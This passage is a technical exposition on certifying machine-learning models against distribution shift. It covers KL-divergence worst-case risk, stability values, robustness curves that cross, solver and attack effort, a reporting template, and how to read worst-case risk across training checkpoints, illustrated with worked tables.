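The verdict changes only once along each row, because a larger budget can never lower the worst-case error rate. For the same reason, people who agree only on ranges for the budget and threshold need to check only the largest budget with the lowest threshold. Suppose they agree on a budget between 0.02 and 0.05 nats and a threshold between 8% and 10%. At 8% the stability value is 0.053 nats, which is above the largest budget, so the classifier passes everywhere in those ranges.

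The test error affects the result too:

| Threshold | Stability value at 1% test error | At 2% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.144 | 0.084 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.429 | 0.298 | 0.225 |

If the test error is 3% instead of 2%, the largest divergence the classifier can tolerate at a 10% error threshold falls from 0.084 to 0.053 nats. This changes only one verdict in the grid, from pass to fail, at a 5% threshold and a budget of 0.01 nats, but the classifier barely passes at a 10% threshold and a budget of 0.05 nats. If the 2% comes from 40 errors in 2,000 cases, sampling error alone leaves three verdicts undecided: those for a 5% threshold with a budget of 0.01 nats, 10% with 0.1 nats, and 20% with 0.3 nats.

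### Why the first part of the budget costs most

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, worked out how the worst case behaves when the KL budget is small. If the loss has mean m, variance v and third central moment κ, which measures how lopsided its distribution is, then

W(ρ) ≈ m + √(2vρ) + κρ / (3v)

The first two terms follow from the dual formula, which gives the worst case as the smallest value of (ρ + ln M(λ))/λ. For small λ, ln M(λ) is close to λm + λ²v/2, so this expression is approximately m + ρ/λ + λv/2. Its minimum is m + √(2vρ), at λ = √(2ρ/v).

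Because of the square root, the worst-case error rate rises steeply when the budget is near zero and more slowly after that. For the 2% classifier, the first 0.01 nats add 2.3 percentage points, while going from 0.10 to 0.11 nats adds only about 0.6. An analyst who sets a tiny budget to be lenient therefore still allows for a good deal of the possible increase in error.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-case sensitivity*, derive the same square-root growth for every smooth f-divergence, whereas with total variation or a Wasserstein distance the worst case at first rises linearly. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also finds that the standard deviation of the loss determines how fast the worst case rises for a small budget, when the analyst is also unsure of the model's parameters.

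For a 0-1 loss, v is p(1 − p) and κ/v is 1 − 2p. The approximation can then be compared with the exact worst case:

| Budget (nats) | Square-root term only | With Lam's last term | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.01 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 0.05 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.8% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

The square-root term alone underestimates the worst-case error, so it can certify a model that should fail. At 0.1 nats, it would certify the classifier for a 10% threshold, although the true worst case is 10.9%. The estimate is too low because errors are rare, which gives the loss a long upper tail and makes κ positive. The approximation is useful for understanding the shape of the curve, but the verdict should use the exact formula, which is just as quick to compute.

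### Why small margins are expensive

Solving the square-root formula for the budget gives the stability value for thresholds close to the average loss:

S(r) ≈ (r − m)² / (2v)

The margin r − m enters as a square, so halving it divides the budget that the model can withstand by about four. For the 2% classifier:

| Threshold | Margin | Approximation (nats) | Exact (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | 0.163 | 0.084 |
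| 6% | 4 points | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| 4% | 2 points | 0.010 | 0.0079 |
| 3% | 1 point | 0.0026 | 0.0022 |

The exact value falls by factors of 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6, which approach four as the margin shrinks. The approximation is again too large, by a factor of almost two at a 10% threshold.

The company that routes customer requests had a break-even threshold of 10%, but if it wants to keep at least half of its savings, the threshold is 6%. This change cuts the largest budget from 0.084 to 0.027 nats, so the classifier no longer passes at 0.05.

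### Three ways to run a queue

Namkoong and colleagues tested how far a ranking depends on the threshold in their study of scheduling. They simulated a single server that handles three types of job. Each job costs a fixed weight times the square of the time it spends in the system, with weights of 1, 3 and 6, and the total cost of a run is the loss. They compared three policies:

- an index rule, which serves the job with the highest product of two numbers, how fast its cost is rising and how fast the server can finish jobs of its type
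- a learned policy, which they trained by reinforcement learning on the same simulator
- first in, first out

They set the threshold at 3,721, about twice the learned policy's average cost.

| Policy | Average cost | Stability value (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Index rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| Learned policy | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| First in, first out | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The index rule's lead over the learned policy is small and hardly matters for certification. All three policies pass with a budget of 0.1 nats, only first-in, first-out fails at 0.2, and all three fail at 0.3. The index rule and the learned policy get different verdicts only if the budget is between 0.225 and 0.236 nats. The table also has no error bars for the stability values, so I wouldn't put much weight on a difference of 0.011.

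Varying the threshold gives better evidence. Over a wide range, the index rule's lead grew as the threshold rose. The ranking therefore holds under a more lenient threshold, but it may not hold under one close to the average costs.

Namkoong and colleagues also ran the policies under five specific shifts: a steady increase in the arrival rate, a sudden jump in arrivals, a slower server, a slower server combined with increasing arrivals, and arrivals that rose and fell in cycles. The index rule handled these shifts much better than the learned policy, even though it kept using the original service rates when the server slowed down.

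This supports the ranking, but four of the five shifts put more load on the server, and earlier theory had already shown that the index rule handles surges in demand well. The simulations also can't confirm that 0.236 nats is the right figure, only that the index rule ranks above the learned policy.

### When the solver runs out of time

Every verdict in the grid is either "certified" or "refuted" because the formula is exact. For a neural network whose inputs can move, changing the budget can also change how much a solver can prove.

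*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) tests classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. A generative model takes an image and a short list of numbers and produces a distorted version, such as a digit sheared so that it slants. The budget δ limits how far these numbers can be from their typical values. A solver then tries to prove that the classifier is right about every distorted image within the budget. The solver uses a simplified version of the network, and whenever the simplification produces a false counterexample, it refines the simplification and tries again.

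The solver had 20 minutes for each image. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images it certified:

| Distortion | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear, digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation, digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Scale, digits | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Brightness, digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Fog, photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |

For shear, doubling the budget to 0.2 eliminates almost all the certificates, leaving 96 images uncertified. The study suggests that developers use such figures to find distortions to which a network is especially vulnerable, but the published counts combine images for which the solver found a real counterexample with images on which it ran out of time. The true number of failures could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 96.

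Other results from the same study suggest that the solver's limits matter here. Across six pairs of generative models and digit classifiers, a quick method proved robustness to shear up to an average δ of 0.08 to 0.10. Refinement raised the average to between 0.12 and 0.16 for the same classifiers. The drop from 76 to 4 occurs around the δ values where even the best available proofs tend to fail, so part of it may be due to the solver rather than the classifier.

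The remedy is to report three counts: images proved safe, images with a counterexample, and images left unresolved. Suppose that 4 of 100 images are proved safe, 30 have counterexamples and 66 are unresolved. The worst-case error rate on these images is then between 30% and 96%, so the model fails a 10% threshold. With only 5 counterexamples, the verdict would be undecided, and a longer run might settle it. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes the shear task as a benchmark, so its results also show how newer solvers do on it.

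### Curves that cross

Plotting worst-case risk against the budget gives a curve for each model. If two curves cross, the better model depends on the budget. Hu and colleagues proved that worst-case error rate under an unrestricted KL budget ranks models in the same order as test error, so those curves never cross. Curves can cross only if the loss is graded, the shifts are restricted, or the inputs can move.

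Suppose one system misroutes 2% of requests at €20 each, and another misroutes 25% at €2 each. Their average costs are €0.40 and €0.50 per request, but the second system has the lower worst-case average cost once the divergence budget exceeds just 0.0012 nats. At 0.05 nats, the worst case is €1.56 for the first system and €0.79 for the second. Gotoh and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a decision with a low average cost but a wide spread is best for small budgets, and one with a higher average but a narrower spread can become better as the budget grows.

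The satellite-image study by Li and colleagues has a crossing of this kind, because the model with the lowest average loss did worse than the CLIP-based one on small groups. In their warfarin study, by contrast, the choice of group size doesn't affect the choice of model. They compared linear regression, ridge regression, boosted trees and a random forest on data from 4,788 patients. The linear model's worst-group error stayed close to the others' for every group size, down to 5% of patients, so the simplest model is good enough.

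Researchers in adversarial robustness, who study inputs that someone has altered to cause mistakes, have documented crossings most thoroughly. Their budget ε limits how far each single input can move. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing the error rate at one ε with a curve over all of them. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then compared published models on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The budget here is the largest change to any colour value, and the figures are error rates under attack:

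| Budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin method with adversarial training | Universal margin method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training performs best at the smallest budget and worst at the largest, and all three budgets are within the range researchers normally use. Yet Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers from major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for a single budget.

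They also proved that two classifiers' curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier does better at every budget on the first list and the other does better at every budget on the second. The proof places cases at alternating distances from the two decision boundaries, so that each increase in the budget reaches a new batch of cases for one classifier and then for the other.

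More recent models behave similarly. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) evaluated 20 robust models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, varying the budget around the usual reference value. Seventeen of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking when the budget was measured as the overall length of the change, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places when the budget was measured as the largest change to any colour value. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which compares models trained for different budgets, likewise finds that robustness at one budget doesn't carry over to another.

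Some apparent crossings may come from the solver. In the shear study, a digit classifier with invariant training had certificates for 91.4% of images at a budget of 0.05, compared with 73.2% for one with ordinary training. At 0.1 the order reversed, with 37.0% for invariant training and 62.4% for ordinary training. These figures count only successful proofs, so the classifier with invariant training might be harder to analyse at the larger budget rather than less stable.

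A crossing in ε also may not appear under a Wasserstein certificate, which limits the average movement. Suppose models A and B both make no errors on the test data. Half of A's cases lie 1 unit from an input it gets wrong and the rest lie 10 units away, while all of B's cases lie 1.5 units away. If every case can move by 1 unit, A's error rate is 50% and B's is zero. At 2 units, A's is still 50% and B's is 100%, so the curves have crossed. But raising the error rate to 10% takes an average movement of 0.1 units for A and 0.15 for B, and B remains more stable for every error threshold up to about 53%. An analyst should therefore look for crossings in the measure the certificate uses.

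### How hard the attack searched

The effort put into an attack is another choice, separate from the budget. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, kept the budget fixed and increased the number of search steps from 10 to 200. They tested 42 pretrained image models, each with a simple classifier on top, and measured survival, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under attack.

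Survival fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2 percentage points for DINO ViT-S/16. Survival in the short attack did not predict the drop, with a rank correlation of −0.006 across the 42 models. A ranking by a weak attack can therefore be badly wrong even when everyone agrees on the budget.

Running the long attack on every model took 41 hours of graphics-card time, compared with about 2 for the short one. Huang and colleagues found a way to decide which models need it:

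1. Measure the right answer's lead over its closest rival for each image.
2. Calculate from the gradient how far the most damaging allowed step should reduce this lead.
3. Take that step, then run the 10-step attack, and see how much further the attack reduces the lead.
4. Divide this extra reduction by the predicted one. They call the result drift.

A model with high drift has weaknesses that its gradient at the original image doesn't reveal, so a longer search is likely to find more of them. The median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later drop in survival. The 11 models with the highest drift were all among the 17 that lost at least 20 points, while picking 11 models by survival in the short attack would have found 5 of the 17.

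For a certificate, the extra steps can turn an "undecided" verdict into "refuted", but never into "certified".

### The objection to reporting a curve

A full curve lets people quote whichever point favours them. The vendor of the 2% classifier can quote the pass at 0.05 nats, and a competitor can quote the failure at 0.1. Risse and colleagues illustrate the danger with two classifiers, either of which can look far better depending on the budget chosen. At one budget, the first has an error rate of 50% and the second has an error rate of 0%. At twice that budget, the first still has 50% and the second has 100%.

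The analyst should fix one main pair of budget and threshold in advance, give reasons for it, and let only that pair decide the official verdict. The analyst should also show the curve beside the verdict, over a range fixed in advance. If the classifier passes at the main pair but fails just beyond it, the verdict is still a pass, but readers can see how close the classifier came to failing.

Leaving out the error curve would be worse, because developers may tune their models to a single announced budget. Risse and colleagues found signs of this in models trained to withstand a change of 0.1 on two image datasets. The slope of the error curve changed at roughly that budget, as though training had moved some failures just beyond the range that the test would check. Namkoong and colleagues recommend plotting stability around the chosen threshold even when the analyst knows the right threshold.

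The curve should cover every budget seriously proposed, but stop before the question becomes meaningless. For changes to images, Risse and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between images of different classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the closest pair of handwritten digits from different classes differs by up to 0.88 in a pixel, compared with 0.07 for German traffic signs. A budget of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for the digits, but large enough to turn one traffic sign into another.

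Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a budget. They divide the area under a model's accuracy curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the most robust model in the pool for each image. This gives a single ranking, which is a sensible way to summarise a benchmark but unsuitable for certification, because strong results at budgets nobody expects can offset a failure at the budget that matters.

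### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for the request classifier, with a main pair of 10% and 0.05 nats. The worst-case figures use the upper confidence limit on the test error, so they are higher than those in the grid.

| Item | Entry for the request classifier |
|---|---|
| Loss | 1 for a misrouted request, 0 otherwise |
| Error threshold and reason | 10%; the classifier saves €2 per request and an error costs €20 |
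| Shifts covered | Any reweighting of existing kinds of request; no new kinds |
| Divergence | KL(Q‖P), natural logarithm |
| Budget and reason | 0.05 nats; the monthly review of 200 labelled requests would catch the worst shift of this size about four times in five |
| Date of these choices | Before anyone computed the certificate |
| Test result | 40 errors in 2,000 requests; one-sided 95% limits of 1.5% and 2.6% |
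| Worst-case error rate | 9.0% |
| Stability value at the threshold | 0.064 nats |
| Verdict | Certified |
| Changes that would end the pass | A budget above 0.064 nats, a threshold of 9.0% or lower, or an upper limit on test error above 3.1% |
| Worst-case error rate at other budgets | 5.1% at 0.01 nats, 12.4% at 0.1, 22.1% at 0.3 |
| Stability value at other thresholds | 0.009 nats at 5%, 0.25 at 20% |
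| Method and effort | Exact formula; for a solver or an attack, the time limit, steps and restarts |
| Unresolved cases | None; for a solver, the numbers proved safe, refuted and unresolved |
| Expiry | When a monthly review finds more than 12 errors, or the error-rate monitor raises an alarm |

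## Reading worst-case risk across training checkpoints

The template describes one finished model, but training produces many checkpoints. A developer who saves one every thousand steps can compute the worst-case risk of each and plot it as a curve. The curve can help the developer choose a checkpoint to deploy, but it is easy to misread, partly because papers on stability contain another plot that looks very similar.

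### Two plots that look alike

Blanchet and colleagues plot expected loss against epochs, where each epoch is a step in the search for the most damaging shift. The height of the curve is the weighted loss on the shifted data at that step. The model stays fixed throughout, so the plots do not record training, even though "epoch" in machine learning usually means one pass through the training data.

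These curves end at the threshold because the search steers the weighted loss towards r. They settle at 0.5 when the threshold is a cross-entropy of 0.5, and at 30% when it is an error rate of 30%. A robust model and a fragile one would therefore end at the same height. They would differ in the size of the shift required to reach the threshold, which the plot doesn't show.

If the analyst fixes the divergence budget instead of the error threshold, the search levels off at the highest loss it can find within that budget. That loss describes the model, but it is a single result and covers only that model.

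| | Search plot | Checkpoint curve |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Steps of the search | Steps of training |
| What changes along it | The shifted data | The model |
| What each point is | An unfinished search | A finished search at one checkpoint |
| What a flat end means | The search has stopped changing its answer | The last few checkpoints have similar worst-case risk |

### Building a checkpoint curve

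Points on a checkpoint curve are comparable only if nothing but the model differs between them:

1. Decide before training which checkpoints to test.
2. Set aside test cases that play no part in training, and use the same ones at every checkpoint.
3. Fix the loss, the divergence and the budget. A budget estimated from a model's own worst region would be different at each checkpoint, so it can't be used here.
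4. Give the search the same number of steps and restarts each time.
5. Plot upper and lower confidence limits, not just the estimate.

Checkpoint spacing matters most early in training. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tested image models every 50 steps for the first 700 steps, then every 1,000 steps until step 3,000, and every 6,000 steps after that. They considered one test per epoch too coarse, because fine-tuned models can converge within a few epochs.

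Even when every checkpoint is attacked for the same number of steps, one can look more robust only because a short attack works less well on it. Huang and colleagues found that a model's survival rate under a 10-step attack barely predicted how much further that rate would fall under 200 steps. Running a long attack on the best checkpoint, the last one and a few in between is a way to check for this that takes little compute.

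The confidence limits are often wide. With 40 errors in 2,000 cases and a KL budget of 0.1 nats, the one-sided 95% limits on worst-case error are about 9.6% and 12.4%. Two checkpoints can differ noticeably and still have overlapping limits, so it is better to compare them case by case. Suppose one checkpoint makes 40 errors and another makes 56 on the same 2,000 cases, with 30 errors in common. The limits on their error rates overlap, but of the 36 cases that exactly one checkpoint gets wrong, 26 are errors by the second. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of only about 1%.

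### When the curve adds nothing to test error

Hu and colleagues proved that with 0-1 loss and an unrestricted f-divergence, worst-case error depends only on test error. The worst-case curve across checkpoints is therefore the test-error curve on a different scale, and it adds no separate evidence. For example, if test error falls from 5% to 3% to 2% during training, worst-case error at a budget of 0.1 nats falls from 17.3% to 13.3% to 10.9%.

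Cross-entropy curves do contain something else, but it may just be confidence. For a classifier with two possible answers, define the margin of a case as the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. A positive margin means the model is right, and the loss is

loss = ln( 1 + exp(−margin) )

Suppose that 98% of cases have a margin of 4 and 2% have a margin of −2. The losses are 0.018 and 2.127. The worst shift of 0.1 nats raises the share of wrong cases to 10.9%, so the worst-case loss is

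0.891 × 0.018 + 0.109 × 2.127 ≈ 0.25

If further training triples every margin, the model gives the same answers and its worst-case error is still 10.9%. But the loss on a wrong case is now 6.002 and the loss on a right one is almost zero, so the worst-case loss is 0.109 × 6.002, or about 0.65.

| Margins multiplied by | Average loss | Worst-case loss at 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.151 | 0.256 |
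| 0.75 | 0.082 | 0.229 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.654 |

Between 0.75 and 1, the average loss falls while the worst-case loss rises. More confidence lowers the loss on the 98% of cases that the model gets right, which mostly determine the average, but raises it on the cases that the model gets wrong, which have much more weight in the worst-case loss. A developer who sees the two curves move apart could conclude that the model is becoming fragile, even though none of its answers have changed.

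One way to check for this is to plot worst-case error next to worst-case loss. Another is to divide all of a checkpoint's margins by a single number before computing the worst case, choosing the number that minimises average loss on separate data. In the example, this division makes all five rows identical. But if people act directly on the model's probabilities, overconfidence does harm, and the uncorrected curve is the relevant one.

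### A bound that rises as training loss falls

Chu tracked three robustness measures while training the small network that predicts travel times to the centre of Madrid. The loss was the absolute error in the predicted time, and the Wasserstein budget was 0.001 throughout. The Lipschitz bound, the gradient approximation and Chu's layer-by-layer bound all rose as the training loss fell. The layer-by-layer bound fluctuated less than the gradient approximation.

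All three measure how far worst-case risk might exceed the training loss, so this increase does not show that worst-case risk is rising. If the training loss falls from 0.50 to 0.20 while the bound on the excess rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the bound on worst-case risk falls from 0.55 to 0.35. The excess should also rise somewhat during training, because a network that outputs nearly the same travel time everywhere is hardly sensitive to location and has to become more sensitive to make useful predictions.

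The experiment also covers only one small regression task, and the bounds concern shifts away from the training sample. To use the bounds in a checkpoint curve, an analyst should compute them on held-out cases, add the average loss on those cases, and plot the total.

### Robust overfitting

There is much stronger evidence that worst-case risk itself can rise late in training when inputs can change. Rice, Wong and Kolter (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020) trained image classifiers on attacked images and measured their error on attacked test images throughout training. Their budget limits the change to each image separately, so error under attack is not simply a function of ordinary test error.

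On CIFAR-10, they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, after 100 and 150 epochs. Error on attacked test images dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction and then climbed to 51.4% by the end. Error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Largest change to a colour value | Test error under attack, best checkpoint | Test error under attack, end of training |
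|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest test error as the best one slightly exaggerates the gaps. But with 10,000 test images, the standard error of a 43% error rate is about half a percentage point, so this selection can't explain a rise of eight points.

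The finding changed how people read earlier results. TRADES, a newer training method, had reported 43.4% error under attack, which looked like a large improvement on plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues ran plain adversarial training with the same network and attack, kept the best checkpoint, and got 42.3%. When they let TRADES run to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from choosing a good checkpoint. Larger networks had lower error but still overfitted. Of the remedies they tested, only adding automatically labelled images and stopping early clearly beat early stopping alone.

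One might hope that training against a Wasserstein budget avoids the problem, since it limits the average change across all images instead of the change to each. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that it doesn't. They attribute the overfitting partly to the training data being a finite sample, which a Wasserstein budget on movement does not account for. Their own method therefore adds a second step. After moving the images, it gives more weight to those with a high loss, within a KL budget of 0.1. (Their KL divergence takes the two distributions in the opposite order from D(Q‖P), so this is not the same as ρ = 0.1.)

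They trained each model for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and repeated every experiment three times. These are the error rates under a 10-step attack with a limit of 8/255:

| Training method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| Wasserstein training | 46.8% | 53.4% |
| Wasserstein training with the KL step | 48.0% | 51.4% |

The KL step cuts the late rise from 6.6 to 3.4 percentage points. But its best checkpoint is worse than the best one from plain Wasserstein training, including on a larger network. A developer who can reliably pick a good checkpoint doesn't seem to gain any robustness from the KL step on this test. Its main benefit is that a poor choice of checkpoint loses less robustness. On CIFAR-100 it reduces the rise by less, from 7.3 to 5.9 points.

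Liu and colleagues also report that test loss under attack rises sharply when overfitting starts, more visibly than the error rate does. Growing confidence in wrong answers could explain part of the rise in loss, but not the rise in the error rate.

### The worst group during training

When the only possible shift is in the shares of named groups, and those shares can change without limit, worst-case error is the highest error rate of any group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained models to minimise this quantity in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In their CelebA task, the model identifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and the groups combine hair colour with gender. In Waterbirds, it distinguishes water birds from land birds, on backgrounds that usually match the bird. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts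 it or does neither.

They compared models trained until they fitted the training data almost perfectly with models trained for a small, fixed number of epochs. The figures are test error rates in the worst group:

| Task | Group-robust training, to convergence | Group-robust training, stopped early | Ordinary training, to convergence | Ordinary training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 58.9% | 11.7% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
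| Waterbirds | 23.1% | 14.0% | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| MultiNLI | 33.6% | 22.3% | 34.3% | 34.0% |

Once a network fits all its training data, every group's training loss is close to zero, so minimising the largest loss makes little difference. Stopping early prevents this but lowers average accuracy, raising overall error on CelebA from 5.3% to 8.2%.

The last two columns show that early stopping is not a general remedy. With ordinary training, the early models were much worse on the worst group in both image tasks. They had learned what works for most cases but had not yet fitted the rare ones.

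Step 2 above uses held-out cases because training error can hide failures on new data. At convergence, the CelebA model made no errors on any group in the training data, so a curve drawn from those data would have ended at zero, but it misclassified 59% of its worst group in new photographs. The held-out set also has to be large, because the smallest CelebA group, blond men, makes up under 1% of the training data. A random test set of 2,000 cases would contain about 17 of them, and an error rate near 50% would then have a standard error of 12 percentage points.

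### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

A curve can also fall because of how the analyst defines robustness. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness, which compares a model with others that have the same accuracy on the original test set. They rescaled the accuracies and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on the original one. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which its accuracy on the shifted set exceeds this prediction.

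One study fine-tuned models pre-trained on large image collections and tested them at every epoch. Their effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then shrank. By the end it had disappeared on a re-collected version of ImageNet, but some remained on two other shifted test sets. Models that started from random weights never had much effective robustness. The peak was higher for larger models and for those with larger, more varied pre-training data.

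The models' accuracy on both test sets was still rising while their effective robustness disappeared. Suppose the fitted line predicts 68% accuracy on shifted data for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 76% for one with 86%. If a model's ordinary accuracy rises from 80% to 86% while its accuracy on shifted data rises from 71% to 76%, it loses its three-point advantage over the line but is five points more accurate on shifted data. A certificate uses an absolute threshold, so the later checkpoint is preferable.

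The 2025 fine-tuning study by Li and colleagues found that accuracy declined during fine-tuning, but only under deliberate attack. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, a common type of image model, with seven methods on several datasets, producing 231 models. The attack could change each colour value by at most 1/255. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy without the attack reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for four of the methods. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%.

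For natural shifts, they fine-tuned on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested on others. This time accuracy rose, levelled off and declined only slightly after convergence. Updating every weight gave the best accuracy under natural shift, averaging 73% compared with 61% for updating only the final layer, but it was below average at combining ordinary accuracy with accuracy under attack on all five datasets used for attacks. A curve for one kind of shift is therefore a poor guide to another, even for the same checkpoints.

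The 2025 results come from image classifiers, and the language result from Sagawa and colleagues is for BERT, a small model by current standards. These results are weak evidence that the curve for a large language model peaks at a similar point, or at all.

### Crossings and flat stretches

If the upper confidence limit on a checkpoint's worst-case risk is below the error threshold r, the analyst can certify that checkpoint for that divergence budget. The certification doesn't extend to later checkpoints, because the risk can rise again with more training. On Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 curve, a threshold of 45% would have been met soon after epoch 100 but missed at the end.

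The time of the crossing also depends on the budget, so a crossing doesn't necessarily mean that anything special happened to the model at that step. Suppose the classifier's true error rate falls gradually, and is 5%, 3%, 2% and 1.5% at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. With a 10% threshold, a budget of 0.05 nats requires an error rate below 3.1%, so the step-2,000 checkpoint is the first to pass. A budget of 0.1 nats requires an error rate below 1.7%, so the step-4,000 checkpoint is the first to pass.

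When a curve comes from an attack, as all the curves under attack described here do, a point above the threshold can refute a certificate, but a drop below the threshold is not enough to issue one.

A flat stretch in the error curve can make training look more settled than it is, because the errors can change while their number stays the same. If two checkpoints each make 40 errors on the same test cases but share only 15 of them, the curve is level even though 50 cases have switched between right and wrong, and some group of users may be much worse off at the later checkpoint.

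Opposite effects can also cancel. In the margin example, raising the margin multiplier from 0.5 to 1 lowers the worst-case loss only from 0.256 to 0.248, although the average loss falls by 60%. Someone who tested only those two checkpoints would miss the dip to 0.229 between them.

A change in the learning rate can abruptly end a stretch of flat error. On CIFAR-10, both the sudden drop in error and the long rise came after the scheduled reduction at epoch 100, so a developer who stopped evaluating at epoch 99 would have missed them. Test error may not have converged even when training error has. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 automatically labelled images, error under attack still varied by about four percentage points around its average over the last five epochs.

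To judge whether training has settled, it is more useful to count the test answers that change between consecutive checkpoints and to check whether the learning rate is due to change.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

The obvious use of the curve is to choose the checkpoint with the lowest worst-case risk for deployment. If the same test data are used to certify that checkpoint, the certificate will be too optimistic, because its measured risk is the lowest partly by chance.

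Suppose that 20 checkpoints each have a true error rate of 2% and make errors independently. On 2,000 test cases, each makes about 40 errors, but the best of the 20 typically makes about 28. The usual 95% upper limit for 28 errors is 1.9%, which is below the true rate. At a 10% threshold, that limit gives a stability value of 0.088 nats instead of the correct 0.084. A confidence limit is supposed to protect against overstating stability, but here it fails in the typical case.

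If every checkpoint is just bad enough that it should fail, each has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. With 20 independent checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Real checkpoints from one training run share most of their errors, so the bias is usually smaller. Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images, and it had 46.9% error under attack on the test set. The checkpoint chosen on the test set itself had 46.7%. They concluded that choosing on the test set did not cause much overfitting to it. A difference of 0.2 points hardly matters when comparing training methods. But a certificate is a guarantee, and a developer can't know in advance how much the checkpoints' errors will overlap.

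There are two standard corrections:

- **Fresh data.** Choose the checkpoint on one set of cases and compute the certificate on another. The number of checkpoints no longer matters, because the second set played no part in the choice.
- **Split confidence.** Use the same cases for both, but compute each checkpoint's limit at a stricter level. With K checkpoints and an overall error probability of 5%, each limit gets 5%/K. The chance that any of the K limits is wrong is then at most 5%, however much the errors overlap, so the limit for the chosen checkpoint is valid too.

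The table compares them for a developer with 2,000 cases in total, assuming that the chosen checkpoint gets 2% of them wrong:

| Procedure | Upper limit on error rate | Stability value at 10% (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, fixed in advance | 2.6% | 0.064 |
| Best of 5, split confidence | 2.9% | 0.057 |
| Best of 20, split confidence | 3.05% | 0.052 |
| Best of 100, split confidence | 3.25% | 0.047 |
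| Choose on 1,000 cases, certify on the other 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.056 |

With a budget of 0.05 nats, the classifier still passes if it was chosen as the best of 20 checkpoints, but the result is inconclusive if it was chosen as the best of 100. Splitting the confidence across checkpoints loosens the bound about as much as halving the data when there are five checkpoints, and more when there are many. If extra labelled cases can be obtained, using fresh data is simpler.

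K has to include every checkpoint the developer looked at, not only those in the final plot. Stopping training as soon as the curve crosses the threshold is also a form of selection, and nobody then knows K beforehand. One solution is to give the k-th checkpoint an error probability of 5% divided by k(k + 1). The total never exceeds 5%, however many checkpoints there are, but the limits for late checkpoints become very strict.

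Test cases can be treated as fresh for only one decision. If the chosen checkpoint fails and the developer trains further and retests on the same cases, those cases have influenced the choice of the new checkpoint. The next certificate then needs either a new test set or a limit adjusted for the failed attempt.
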